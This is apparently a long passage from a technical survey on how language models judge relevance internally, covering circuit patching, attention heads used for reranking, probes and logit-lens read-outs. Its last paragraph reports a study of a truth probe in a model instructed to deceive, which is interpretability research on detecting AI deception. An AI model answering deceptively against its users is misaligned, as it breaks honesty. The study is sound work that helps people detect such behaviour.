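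Feldhus and colleagues traced one circuit for ratings and one for labels. They call the overlap the *latent evaluator* and the rest of each circuit a *task formatter*. In their account, the shared evaluator computes the judgement in the middle and late layers, and format-specific branches near the end turn it into a number or a word.

The overlap between circuits partly supports this. For sentence similarity, the rating and label circuits overlapped through the middle layers about as much as the rating circuits of different tasks did. In the final layers, the overlap between formats was the lowest of the four comparisons. The individual heads support it less well. On the grammar task in Gemma-3-12B, three heads belonged to both circuits, nine only to the rating circuit and five only to the label circuit. The three shared heads are in the last three layers, while the format-specific ones appear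 as early as layer 6.

The name "formatter" also suggests more than the method can detect. The formatters are components that carry differences between the texts in only one of the formats. A component that always favours numbers scores zero, because it gives the same output in both runs of a pair.

To check the circuits, the researchers restored clean values along the top connections in corrupted runs. Restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the gap in expected rating in 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, even though the grammar task in Gemma-3-12B, for example, had about 1.46 million candidate connections. Restoring random connections recovered almost nothing. In the other four combinations, recovery stayed near zero for Gemma-3-12B on reviews and chatbot responses, rose more slowly for Llama on sentence inference, and peaked at about 0.40 for Llama on reviews.

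In Gemma-3-27B, five connections were enough for judging chatbot responses. They are mostly in deep layers, where a value can summarise everything before it, so restoring it is weak evidence of where the model evaluated the response. The circuit also depends on the search method. Feldhus and colleagues compared the connections they found with those found by ACDC, which tests each connection with its own run. On ten pairs of sentence-inference prompts, the overlap was 2 to 3 per cent.

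They then set the shared evaluator's outputs to zero and gave the models knowledge tests. As a control, they zeroed the same number of heads and MLPs chosen at random from outside the evaluator. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after zeroing, with the control's accuracy in brackets.

| Model | Removed | Clinical knowledge | Checking factual claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 head, 9 MLPs | 78 → 48 (20.3) | 81.5 → 84.0 (48.0) |
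| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 MLPs | 76 → 47 (22.3) | 78.5 → 47.5 (48.7) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 heads, 4 MLPs | 79 → 18 (55.7) | 80.5 → 79.5 (76.8) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 MLPs | 88 → 85 (63.0) | 87.0 → 81.0 (74.8) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 MLPs | 79 → 82 (80.0) | 82.5 → 82.5 (81.0) |

Except in Gemma-3-12B, removing the evaluator generally did less damage than removing random components. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that it is specialised for judging in the other four models. That conclusion is too strong for the smaller models, since Qwen2.5-7B still lost 30 points on clinical knowledge and Llama fell to about chance on factual claims. The random components also match the evaluator's in number and type but not in depth, and zeroing an early MLP may do more harm than zeroing a later one. The collapse in judging that they cite as a contrast comes from a different intervention, in which they replaced values along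 the evaluator's connections with ones from the corrupted prompt. That should push the rating towards the opposite answer anyway.

In Gemma-3-12B, removing only the three shared heads lowered the clinical knowledge score from 79 to 63 per cent, while removing three random heads had no effect. Removing the same three heads hardly changed the score on a test in which the model completes a factual sentence without answer options (60.3 to 60.0 per cent). Removing the evaluator's MLPs as well lowered that score to 49.7 per cent, compared with 62.9 for the control. The heads therefore seem to help the model choose between options, which is itself a kind of judgement, and the MLPs seem to help it recall facts. Removing the evaluator from Gemma-3-27B also reduced recall, so the evaluator's entanglement with recall isn't limited to the smaller model.

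In the most direct test of whether the two formats share a judgement, Feldhus and colleagues copied the evaluator's activations from a prompt that the model answered with a high rating into a label prompt that it answered negatively. The table shows the percentage of labels that became positive. An asterisk marks results from 26 pairs or fewer.

| Model | Similarity | Grammar | Responses | Reviews | Inference |
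|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100* | 100 | 66.4 | 99.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1 | 91.7* | 41.2 | 31.2 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 25* | 22.2* | 0 | 4.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 50.0 | 14.9 | 7.7* | 0 | 3.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 96.8 | 0 | 5.3* | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The transfer works very well in Qwen2.5-7B and poorly in most other cases. The paper attributes the failures to the formatters. For example, sentence inference has three competing labels, and the paper argues that the copied signal spreads across them without making any one the winner. It also concedes that in those cases the evaluator's activations could be specific to the rating format.

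A steering experiment gives some support to that second explanation. Adding the average difference between high and low ratings on the grammar task raised Llama's mean rating on sentence inference from 3.32 to 4.98. A difference taken from yes-or-no similarity prompts raised Llama's similarity ratings only from 3.04 to 3.47 and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's. The models seem to share a direction across tasks more reliably than across formats. Even the successful transfers may carry more than a verdict. The evaluator includes MLPs at the tokens of the text, so copying their outputs may replace part of the text's content, which the model then judges again.

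### Testing the split on relevance

The pilot by Liu and colleagues and the study of other judging tasks both found that a new answer format mostly changes the late layers. The pilot is the only direct evidence of this for relevance, since the role experiment shows how a change in the assistant's description reaches the answer. The model may compute relevance once and then convert it into whichever format is required, but this idea is extrapolated from other tasks. It is plausible because sentence similarity and natural language inference also require comparing two texts. However, Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in both relevance studies, is one of the models in which transfer between formats mostly failed.

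The depth of the decisive layers may also vary with the kind of answer requested. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) patched the residual stream in 41 models that judge other models' answers. When a model compared two answers, patching first changed its verdict at a median depth of 58 per cent of the way through the layers. When it scored one answer against a rubric, the first change came only at 90 to 100 per cent. These figures are approximate because they checked only ten depths on a few pairs per model. Asking for a graded relevance score might likewise move the decisive layers later.

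Researchers could test this by asking a model for a grade from 0 to 3, the scale TREC assessors use, in one prompt and for a "yes" or "no" in another. At one layer at a time, they would copy the last token's state from a graded run on a relevant document into a yes-or-no run on an irrelevant one. Copying only that state would avoid overwriting those of the document's tokens. If the answer changed to "yes" rather than to a number, that layer would be a good candidate for where the model holds a judgement that both formats share.

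The two prompts should keep the labels "Document:" and "Query:". When Feldhus and colleagues reworded an instruction, the circuit changed about as much as it did between two halves of the same data. Renaming the labels as well, for instance from "Sentence:" to "Input:", reduced the overlap between the circuits by another 10 to 25 percentage points.

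## Finding the attention heads that connect query and document

A layer's attention output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so patching the whole layer doesn't show which heads are responsible for an effect. Restoring the attention output of Llama's layer 15 at the last token recovers 0.35 of the logit difference on pointwise prompts. That could come from one head or from 32 heads contributing about 0.01 each. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the patching one head at a time. They restored each head's output at the last token, then its output at the query's tokens, and finally only its attention scores from the query's tokens to the document's tokens.

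### Heads at the last token

At the last token, most of the 1,024 heads had effects near zero, especially in the early layers. Two heads, L15H4 and L31H1, had far larger effects than the rest. L15H4 is in the layer where attention had its largest effect. L31H1 is in the final layer, followed only by that layer's MLP and the output matrix, so it can do little except adjust the answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that both heads are critical for producing "yes". Neither head had the largest effect in the experiment on the assistant's role, so information about the document and about the role may reach the last token through partly different heads.

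These effects don't show that either head compares the document with the query, since both may only pass on a relevance judgment made earlier in the model. The heads might also help with any yes-or-no question. Patching them on prompts such as "Is Beijing in Europe?" would test this. If the effects were just as large there, the heads would be part of how the model answers yes-or-no questions in general.

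### Heads at the query

In this prompt, the model can first match the two texts at the query's tokens. Restoring head outputs at those tokens and restoring query-to-document attention scores gave similar patterns, with L8H11, L10H1 and L10H2 among the strongest heads in both. Across heads, the two sets of effects correlated at 0.65 for pointwise prompts and 0.82 for pairwise ones. Liu and colleagues infer that these heads model relevance at least partly through which document tokens the query tokens attend to. However, most heads have almost no effect in either experiment, so a few strong ones can largely determine the correlation.

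A simpler explanation of the pairwise result may also be that the head passes on which of the two passage positions it attended to, rather than the text it found there. The two passages swap places between the runs, so the clean attention scores direct the head to where the relevant passage used to be, which now contains the irrelevant one. If the answer still moves towards "yes", the text at those positions can't be the reason. Information about position is useful for deciding whether the first document is better, but it wouldn't help with a single document.

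Even the strongest heads at the query had effects of only about 0.1. One of the two explanations Liu and colleagues offer, mentioned earlier, is that the query's tokens are identical in both runs, so their activations may not vary much. But attention can still add any amount of information about the document to the query tokens' vectors, so this explanation comes close to restating the result.

Their other explanation is that relevance also depends on knowledge of meaning, which requires several modules to work together. This would resemble the AND circuit described earlier. Restoring the ten strongest heads together would test this, because if they cooperate, their combined effect should be well above the sum of their individual effects. A third possibility is that much of the information never passes through the query's positions, since the instruction's tokens and the last token can attend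 directly to the document and the query.

### The attention interaction score

Liu and colleagues also wanted a measure of how strongly a head connects the two texts that needed no patching. For each query token, they take the largest attention weight that it gives to any document token, and then add up these maxima:

s(q, d) = Σ over query tokens i of max over document tokens k of A(i, k)

A(i, k) is the weight from query token i to document token k in the chosen head. The *attention interaction score* is the difference between the relevant and the irrelevant document:

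S = s(q, relevant) − s(q, irrelevant)

The table shows this calculation for an invented head, using the query "average snowfall nyc" and two passages shortened to four tokens each. The rest of each query token's attention goes to other parts of the prompt.

| Query token | Weights on the relevant passage | Max | Weights on the irrelevant passage | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average | snowfall 0.10, 75 0.30, cm 0.10, NYC 0.05 | 0.30 | snowfall 0.10, closed 0.05, NYC 0.05, airports 0.05 | 0.10 |
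| snowfall | snowfall 0.40, 75 0.20, cm 0.05, NYC 0.05 | 0.40 | snowfall 0.40, closed 0.05, NYC 0.05, airports 0.10 | 0.40 |
| nyc | snowfall 0.05, 75 0.10, cm 0.05, NYC 0.50 | 0.50 | snowfall 0.05, closed 0.05, NYC 0.45, airports 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Sum | | 1.20 | | 0.95 |

The head's score is 1.20 − 0.95 = 0.25. The contributions from "snowfall" and "NYC" nearly cancel because both passages contain those words. Attention from "average" to the figure 75 accounts for 0.20 of the difference. A head that only matched identical words would score close to zero on this pair, but it would score higher if the irrelevant passage shared fewer words with the query. Because the measure takes a maximum, it is also insensitive to heads that spread their attention over a whole sentence.

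Heads with high scores did not reliably have large patching effects. Liu and colleagues describe the correlation as not very obvious, but point out that L8H11 and L10H2 rank high on both measures. They see this as further support for their account, but the support is weak because a loose overall correlation means that many heads must either attend to relevant documents differently without affecting the answer, or affect the answer without having a high score.

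### Ranking documents by attention alone

Another line of research ignores the model's answer and uses its attention as the relevance score. *In-context re-ranking*, from the paper *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers* (2025), puts all the candidates in one prompt, followed by the query. For each document, it adds up the attention that its tokens receive from the query's tokens, averages over the query's tokens, and sums over all heads:

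score(d) = Σ over heads of (1/number of query tokens) · Σ over i in the query, k in d of A(i, k)

The method scores documents by the attention they receive, without having the model generate any text. Some documents attract attention whatever the query, for example because they are long or in a favoured position. To correct for this, the method runs the prompt again with "N/A" in place of the query and subtracts the new scores from the originals. Suppose three documents score 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10 with the real query, and 0.05, 0.28 and 0.08 with "N/A". The corrected scores are 0.15, 0.02 and 0.02. The second document drops from first place because it attracted nearly as much attention without a query.

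Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Relevance Emerges*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 100 candidates per prompt. Without the correction, the average nDCG@10 over eight datasets fell from 0.453 to 0.393, below the 0.436 of the original BM25 order. They write that long documents gain no advantage from their extra tokens because each query token's attention weights sum to 1, but this limits only the total attention, not each document's share. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, collected over 4,000 cases in which the relevant document was at most a fifth as long as the longest irrelevant one. Llama's attention favoured the relevant document in only 31 per cent of these cases without the correction and 59 per cent with it, so much of the length bias remained.

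### Attention layer by layer

Chen and colleagues also ranked documents using one layer's attention at a time. On the 2019 and 2020 TREC queries, nDCG@10 rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and fell towards the end. In Llama, the best of the 32 layers was layer 18, counting from 0. In every model they tested, the best single layer did better than the sum of all layers, which suggests that attention in the other layers dilutes the signal.

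They then kept four layers, the peak and its three neighbours toward the middle of the model, and tested them on nine datasets from BEIR, a collection of search tests from different fields. The table gives average nDCG@10. BM25 scored 0.380.

| Model | Four layers | All layers | Selected four | Peak layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15–18 | 0.481 | 0.483 | 0.480 |
| Mistral-7B | 13–16 | 0.439 | 0.448 | 0.446 |
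| Qwen3-0.6B | 10–13 | 0.418 | 0.416 | 0.373 |
| Qwen3-4B | 18–21 | 0.449 | 0.473 | 0.457 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18–21 | 0.447 | 0.471 | 0.457 |

The larger Qwen models gain the most. Llama gains almost nothing in accuracy, but it can stop after layer 18 and skip the remaining 13 layers. The method fails in Qwen3-0.6B, where using four layers works slightly worse than using all of them, and using the peak layer alone works worse than BM25. Chen and colleagues speculate that the best layers depend more on the task in very small models, so layers chosen on the TREC queries don't suit other collections.

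Their results on BRIGHT, a benchmark of queries that require reasoning, need more caution. Llama's best single layer scored 0.209, compared with 0.175 for all layers, but they chose the best layer for each dataset using its own test results, so 0.209 is a ceiling and shouldn't be expected of a working system. The middle layers were again best on most datasets. The exception was Pony, a dataset about a rare programming language, whose documents are pages of the language's manual. There, the most useful attention came from earlier layers.

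### Query-focused and contrastive heads

Layers are a coarse unit, since one layer can contain both useful and useless heads. The first searches for *retrieval heads* looked for copying. They hid a short answer in a long text and counted how often a head attended most strongly to the very token that the model was writing. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, argue that this misses heads that find paraphrases or related evidence. They instead choose heads whose query tokens give the most attention to documents labelled relevant:

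query-focused score(h) = average attention from the query to the relevant document in head h

Only 8 of Llama's top 32 query-focused heads were also among its top 32 copying heads. Masking the query-focused heads hurt performance on the hidden-answer test itself far more than masking the copying heads did, which suggests that the copying criterion missed heads the model needs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand what makes these heads effective.

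Tran and colleagues object that a head can score well by attending to everything that resembles the query. Their *contrastive heads* have to favour the relevant document over irrelevant ones that are hard to tell apart from it:

contrastive score(h) = e^(a⁺/t) / (e^(a⁺/t) + Σ over irrelevant documents of e^(a⁻/t))

Here a⁺ and a⁻ are the head's attention to the relevant document and to each irrelevant one, and t controls how sharply the score separates them. Suppose head A gives 0.30 to the relevant document and 0.40 to an irrelevant one, while head B gives 0.20 and 0.02. A has the higher query-focused score, but with t = 0.1, the value used for Llama, the contrastive score is 0.27 for A and 0.86 for B.

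The two criteria share only three of their top eight heads in Llama (L13H18, L13H1 and L14H13) and two in Mistral. The contrastive heads are also shallower. In Llama, the top eight have an average layer of 12.8, compared with 15.1 for the query-focused heads, and in Mistral the averages are 14.0 and 17.6. But the criteria differ mostly in how they rank the best heads, since 27 of the top 32 in Llama are the same. None of Llama's top eight contrastive heads is in layers 15 to 18, which Chen and colleagues selected, so a layer can evidently contain an excellent head without having the best total attention.

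Whether contrastive or query-focused heads rank better depends on the test. Tran and colleagues report an average nDCG@10 on BEIR (out of 100) of 52.1 for contrastive heads in Llama and 51.3 for query-focused ones. The gap was widest on finding duplicate questions, at 82.3 to 74.6, where the irrelevant candidates often look much like the right one. In *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking*, Tian, Mo and colleagues (2026) found that query-focused heads did better on BEIR, at 50.0 to 47.5, while contrastive heads did better on BRIGHT, at 19.5 to 18.1. The two studies used different candidates and different selections of BEIR data, so neither result establishes which set is better. Tian and colleagues also trained a small model to choose heads for each query, but this raised the better score only from 50.0 to 50.5 on BEIR and from 19.5 to 19.8 on BRIGHT.

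### Attention from a reasoning trace

These methods all measure attention from the query's tokens, which may offer few clues about what a good document contains. In *RE3RANK*, Yan, Murawaki and colleagues (2026) had a model first write out its reasoning about the question and the candidates, then measured attention from the tokens of that reasoning. With an untrained Qwen3-4B, the share of relevant documents in the top three rose from 69.2 to 71.7 per cent, while the share in first place stayed at 41.1 per cent. One of the two heads also differed between the conditions, so the reasoning may not account for the whole gain.

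Yan and colleagues also varied the length of the reasoning while keeping the weights of their trained 4-billion-parameter model fixed. Using the question's tokens alone lowered the top-three figure by 4.5 points, and the first 64 tokens of reasoning recovered two-thirds of that loss. This test is biased towards reasoning because the model had learned to rank with it. There is still reason to expect some advantage, because the causal mask prevents the question's vectors from changing once the model starts writing, whereas the reasoning tokens can combine the question with facts from several candidates. An experimenter who patches only the query's tokens could therefore miss much of how a model compares the query with the candidates when it reasons before judging relevance.

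Their scan of single heads also includes an example of the weakness that contrastive scoring is meant to correct. L3H5 gave relevant documents the fourth-highest attention of Qwen3-4B's 1,152 heads, but ranking by that head alone scored 60.9 in nDCG@10, below the 64.1 of the original document order. The strongest head, L23H10, scored 70.5 and placed 55 per cent of the relevant documents in its top three. Other strong heads typically found only 9 per cent of the relevant documents it missed, while the original order found 24 per cent. The strong heads therefore largely duplicate one another, which helps explain why different sets of heads can rank almost equally well.

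### Attention to a document and use in the answer

High attention to a relevant document shows that a head can tell documents apart. It doesn't show that the model's "yes" or "no" depends on that head. At query token i, a head adds

output(i) = Σ over positions k of A(i, k) · v(k) · W

to the residual stream, where v(k) is the value vector at position k and W is the head's output matrix. The attention weight is only one factor. A weight of 0.60 on a token whose value would push the answer towards "yes" by 0.1 contributes 0.06, while a weight of 0.05 on a token with a push of 4 contributes 0.20. Later layers can also ignore what a head writes or cancel it. And a head may attend to relevant documents because some earlier component has already identified them, in which case its attention reflects the judgement without helping to produce it.

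A model's attention and its written answers don't always rank documents equally well. When Chen and colleagues gave Llama 100 documents at once, ranking by attention from all layers scored 0.457, while the model's written ranking scored 0.428. When the model compared only three documents at a time, its written choices scored higher than attention, 0.475 to 0.461. If the written answer simply reflected the attention, the two should rank documents about equally well in both settings.

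The depths don't match well either. In Llama, attention from the query separates documents best in layers 15 to 18, where patching the query's tokens has by then almost no effect. The heads in those layers may be reading information that the yes-or-no answer no longer depends on at those tokens. The prompts differ too much to be sure, since one asks about a single document and the other lists a hundred.

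L8H11 is the best candidate for a head that both finds relevant documents and affects the verdict. It is among the strongest heads in Liu and colleagues' patching experiments and among the top eight contrastive heads that Tran and colleagues list for the same model, assuming that both number layers and heads from 0. Eight heads picked at random would include at least one of L8H11, L10H1 and L10H2 only about 2 per cent of the time. Some overlap was more likely than that, however, because both methods favour heads that treat relevant and irrelevant documents differently.

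A direct test would be to restore the attention scores of all eight contrastive heads together in the yes-or-no prompt and compare the effect with the effect of restoring the scores of eight random heads from the same layers.

### A cross-encoder that computes a form of BM25

Lu, Chen and Eickhoff went further with the 12-layer reranker in which "Quebec" and "Toronto" acted through the same four heads. They assigned specific calculations to its components and compared the whole with BM25, which scores a document as

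BM25 = Σ over query terms of IDF · f · (k + 1) / (f + k · (1 − b + b · length/average length))

IDF (inverse document frequency) is high for terms that occur in few documents, f is the number of times the term occurs in this document, and k and b are constants. Each further occurrence of a term adds less than the one before. With k = 1.2 and a document of average length, one occurrence multiplies the IDF by 1, two by 1.38 and ten by 1.96. A longer document lowers the value of each occurrence.

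Lu and colleagues found a counterpart to each part of the formula. Some heads compute a *soft* term frequency, in which a query word attends to copies of itself and to words with related meanings. In the edits described earlier, this frequency levelled off as matches accumulated and fell as the document got longer. The embedding matrix stores information about how rare each word is in a simple pattern. Later heads, including the four in layer 10, combine this rarity information with the soft term frequencies and carry the result to the token from which the model computes its score.

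Softmax attention can produce two of these properties without any extra machinery. Suppose that a document contains n copies of a query word, each with raw attention score s, and that the exponentiated scores of all other tokens add up to C. The total weight on the copies is

n · e^s / (n · e^s + C) = n / (n + C/e^s)

This has the same form as BM25's f/(f + constant). If C/e^s is 1.2, one copy receives 0.45 of the attention, two together receive 0.63 and ten together receive 0.89, the same proportions as in the BM25 example. Adding unrelated words increases C and lowers the weight on each copy, much as increasing document length does in BM25.

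The account of the cross-encoder is more complete than the one for Llama because it covers what the heads calculate as well as where they are. But the cross-encoder is also easier to explain. It was trained to output a relevance score and does nothing else, whereas Llama has to infer the task from an instruction. It also has no causal mask, so query and document tokens can attend to each other.

Llama may therefore use different calculations, but researchers could test it with the same edits. They could add copies of "snowfall" to a passage one at a time and record both L8H11's attention to them and the effect of patching that head. If L8H11 computes a soft term frequency that affects the answer, both measurements should rise quickly at first and then level off, and replacing the copies with a related word such as "snow" should produce similar but lower curves.

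## Comparing patching with probes and vocabulary read-outs

Probes and the logit lens read a model's internal values without changing them, unlike patching. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from these values, and the logit lens converts an intermediate vector into scores for words. Researchers have used both methods to find information about relevance inside language models, though often at different depths than with patching.

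Whether these results conflict depends on the claim each one is meant to support. Mukherjee and Sitaram, who study models that judge chatbot answers, separate three claims that are easy to confuse. The table applies them to relevance information in a single layer.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability | An observer can predict from the layer's values whether the document is relevant | A probe or a lens |
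| Causal influence | Changing the layer's values changes the answer | Patching, or adding or removing a value |
| Causal use | In an ordinary run, the model reaches its answer through that particular information | Interventions on that information alone, with values the model normally produces |

For their own judges, Mukherjee and Sitaram say that they have shown decodability and influence but not use.

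### How a probe works

A linear probe takes the vector h at one layer and position, multiplies each entry by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

p(relevant) = 1/(1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that p is high for documents that people labelled relevant and low for the others. The language model stays fixed. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method, which researchers have used on many models and linguistic properties. Each vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, so a probe could memorise a few thousand training examples. Experimenters therefore penalise large weights and test the probe on examples not used in training.

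The training labels can also come from the model. In *RidgeRank*, Yang and Zhao (2026) fitted a linear read-out at layer 21 of two rerankers for page images, using each reranker's final "yes" minus "no" score as the target. Such a probe shows how early the model's answer becomes predictable, whether or not the answer is right, while a probe fitted to human labels can find relevance information that doesn't show up in the model's answer.

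High accuracy on either target is evidence only that the information can be decoded. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the information may be left over from earlier processing, and that later layers may never read it.

### How the logit lens works

The logit lens applies the model's final rescaling step and output matrix to an intermediate vector. For a yes-or-no prompt, it gives a logit difference at every layer l:

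lens(l) = (u_yes − u_no) · norm(h(l))

Here u_yes and u_no are the rows of the output matrix for "yes" and "no". At the last layer, the read-out equals the model's actual logit difference. *PatchLens* (2026) describes a read-out from an earlier layer as the answer the model would give if it had to answer at that layer, and cautions that later layers may overwrite it.

The formula resembles a probe whose direction comes from the output matrix instead of training. The lens therefore needs no labels, but it misses relevance information that the model stores in any other direction. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) gives this as a reason to supplement the lens with patching. The lens is also unreliable in early layers. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), it probably can't decode the vectors properly there. That paper uses a *tuned lens*, which applies a trained linear transformation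 to each layer's vector before decoding it.

Liu and colleagues applied the output matrix to the outputs of the two heads with the largest patching effects at Llama's last token. "Yes" or "no" consistently scored highest for L31H1, while the top words for L15H4 looked somewhat random. This difference is consistent with the heads' positions, since L31H1 is in the final layer and sixteen more layers can transform L15H4's output. The vocabulary read-out alone would have given no reason to suspect that L15H4 mattered.

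### Probing for relevance layer by layer

*Probing Ranking LLMs* (2024) probed RankLlama, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for ranking, for hand-built features such as the similarity of the query's and document's word counts. Bernardelle and colleagues later probed six instruction-tuned models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, for the human relevance label instead.

They mainly used the 54 queries of TREC Deep Learning 2020, with 11,386 passages graded from 0 to 3. They gave each model an UMBRELA-style prompt, saved the last token's residual stream after every layer, and trained one probe per layer. They kept all passages for a query in the same data split, so the probes were always tested on new queries. They chose the layer using separate validation queries. Choosing it afterwards on the test queries, which gives an upper bound, usually improved the result very little.

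They measured agreement with the human labels by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two people who each label a random 30 per cent of passages relevant will agree on 58 per cent of all the passages, but their kappa is 0. The table compares the probes with the labels the models wrote. A passage counts as relevant at grade 1 or higher in one column and at grade 2 or higher in the other.

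| Model | Grade 1 or higher: probe / written label | Grade 2 or higher: probe / written label |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.354 / 0.381 | 0.272 / 0.333 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.344 / 0.321 | 0.298 / 0.353 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.364 / 0.306 | 0.324 / 0.375 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.346 / 0.185 | 0.248 / 0.168 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 0.379 / 0.241 | 0.237 / 0.165 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.331 / 0.193 | 0.237 / 0.182 |

At the looser threshold, Llama's probe agrees with people nearly twice as well as its written labels do. Qwen2.5-7B's written labels do slightly better than its probe, but the difference is small compared with the variation between test folds (standard deviation 0.083 for the probe and 0.101 for the written labels).

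Bernardelle and colleagues infer that a model can hold relevance information that its answer doesn't express. For Llama, much of the gap between the probe and the written labels may come from lenient grading. People graded 32 per cent of the passages 1 or higher, but Llama did so for 76 per cent of the passages for which it produced a readable label. With proportions that different, kappa could not exceed about 0.25, even if Llama had included every passage that people considered relevant. Unlike the written labels, the probe had learned from human labels where to set the threshold. Qwen2.5-7B graded 34 per cent of passages 1 or higher, almost the human rate, and its probe does no better than its written labels.

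A fairer comparison would use the probe's training labels to set a cut-off on the model's own output scores. If the probe still did better, the model would be losing relevance information between the probed layer and the output. If the gap closed, the problem would only be that Llama's relevance scores are too high.

In all six models, the probes were weak in the early layers and strongest in the middle-to-late ones. Bernardelle and colleagues also recorded which layer worked best for each query, and these layers were concentrated in the second half of the model. They were more spread out at the stricter threshold, perhaps because it is harder to distinguish a passage that answers the query from one that is merely on topic.

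Bernardelle and colleagues found a similar rise with depth in the English part of MIRACL, a collection of Wikipedia passages, so the rise isn't simply a product of the TREC queries. Some TREC queries have many more relevant passages than others, so a probe could gain agreement by recognising the kind of query. That wouldn't help with MIRACL, where they gave each query one relevant and one irrelevant passage.

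They also used MIRACL to test whether probes transfer between languages. They sampled 250 queries in each of seven languages (English, Chinese, French, Arabic, Japanese, Swahili and Telugu), trained probes on one language and tested them on the others. Transferred probes recovered some of the relevance signal but did worse than probes trained on the test language. Their accuracy also rose with depth, but it peaked at layers spread across the second half of the model, while probes trained and tested on the same language more often peaked in the last sixth.

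Bernardelle and colleagues interpret the transfer as evidence of a partly shared representation of meaning, because surface overlap should have produced earlier peaks. That is plausible, but other explanations are possible. The answer labels are 0 and 1 in every language, so a probe on a late layer could partly detect the answer the model is about to give. A model could also count matching words separately in Arabic and in French and store both counts in the same direction, which would let the probe transfer even if the model didn't compare meanings.

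### Preference judges

Mukherjee and Sitaram combined probes, lenses and patching on the same models, which no study of search relevance has done at this scale. The models act as judges, reading a question and two chatbot answers and choosing the better one. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, a test in which the worse answer looks better, 50 judges agreed with people only 45.6 per cent of the time, after correction for a preference for the first or second answer. A probe on the residual stream reached 84.6 per cent.

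Most of the probe's accuracy could have come from detecting length, because always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9 per cent on this test. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the part of the probe's input that length and eight other surface features could predict. Accuracy fell to 68.6 per cent, compared with 50.7 per cent for a probe trained on shuffled labels, so about half of the original lead over shuffled labels remained. On a subset in which length no longer favoured either answer, a probe scored 68.4 per cent, while the verdicts scored 48.2 per cent.

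These controls cover only the features the researchers measured, but they would be equally useful for studying relevance. Before fitting the probe, an experimenter could remove what BM25 scores, shared words and document length predict. Any remaining accuracy would be better evidence that the model represents whether a passage answers the query.

Probing the internal values helped much less on tests without misleading surface features. Across eight benchmarks, the probes' gain over the raw verdict correlated at 0.90 with how well length alone predicted the human preference. On two of the eight, probes did slightly worse than verdicts averaged over both answer orders, scoring 54.0 against 54.5 per cent on JudgeBench and 56.3 against 58.2 per cent on HH-RLHF.

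Probes also had no advantage when judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric. Mukherjee and Sitaram had predicted this, because a judge that sees only one answer can't prefer it to another for its length or position. But neither the judges' written scores nor the probes' predictions tracked human scores. On the two rubric benchmarks, the written scores correlated with human scores at −0.006 and 0.013, and the probes' predictions at 0.017 and −0.053. The test therefore can't distinguish judges whose outputs express all the useful information they contain from judges that contain none.

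Pointwise relevance prompts also present one text at a time, and on these the probes for Llama, Aya and Gemma clearly beat the labels the models write. Mukherjee and Sitaram expect internal values to help whenever the output stage introduces the error, and they give badly calibrated scores as another example. Llama's relevance grades are badly calibrated in this way because they are too generous.

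### Patches and lenses at different depths

Mukherjee and Sitaram copied the last token's residual stream between runs that presented the two answers in opposite orders. These patches first flipped the verdict at a median depth of 0.58, while a lens first matched the final verdict at a median depth of 0.91. In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, the patch flipped the verdict at an earlier depth than the lens matched it.

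The patching depth is only approximate, but that imprecision is too small to explain the gap. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest that the middle layers hold the decisive information in a form that later layers can use but a linear read-out can't yet recover. A simpler possibility, at least for the logit lens, is that the information is already encoded linearly, but in a different direction from the answer words.

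Vocabulary read-outs of single components miss much of the mechanism for the same reason. *Direct logit attribution* multiplies a component's output by the difference between the two answers' rows in the output matrix, as Liu and colleagues did in a simpler form for two heads. It differs from attribution patching, which uses gradients. Mukherjee and Sitaram ranked components by the effect of disabling them, and across 41 judges this ranking correlated at only 0.31 with the one from direct logit attribution. Attribution peaked at layer 30, while the effect of disabling components peaked at layer 18. In a related analysis of the judges' biases, 82 per cent of the effect travelled through later components, a route that direct attribution leaves out.

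The lens sometimes lags less than this. Fan and colleagues used it on yes-or-no relevance prompts in Qwen3-VL, the model their image and video reranker is built on. The lens reached about 95 per cent of the final reranking accuracy in less than 60 per cent of the layers. On general questions about images, it approached the final accuracy only around layer 22 or later, so relevance seems to become readable unusually early in this model.

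The contrast with the preference judges comes partly from the criterion. Reranking depends only on the order of the candidates. If the lens gives three documents logit differences of −1, −3 and −6, and the final differences are 4, −2 and −5, the lens ranks them correctly but produces "no" for the first document, where the model will answer "yes". Mukherjee and Sitaram require a match with the final verdict, so an intermediate layer with a constant bias towards one answer can fail their test and still rank well.

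### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe's direction can mix information that affects the answer with information that doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model answered "True" or "False" under an instruction to deceive. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a vector into many separate features, and ranked the features by their alignment with the probe and again by how sensitive the answer was to them. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but most of the features best aligned with the probe were not among those the answer was most sensitive to.

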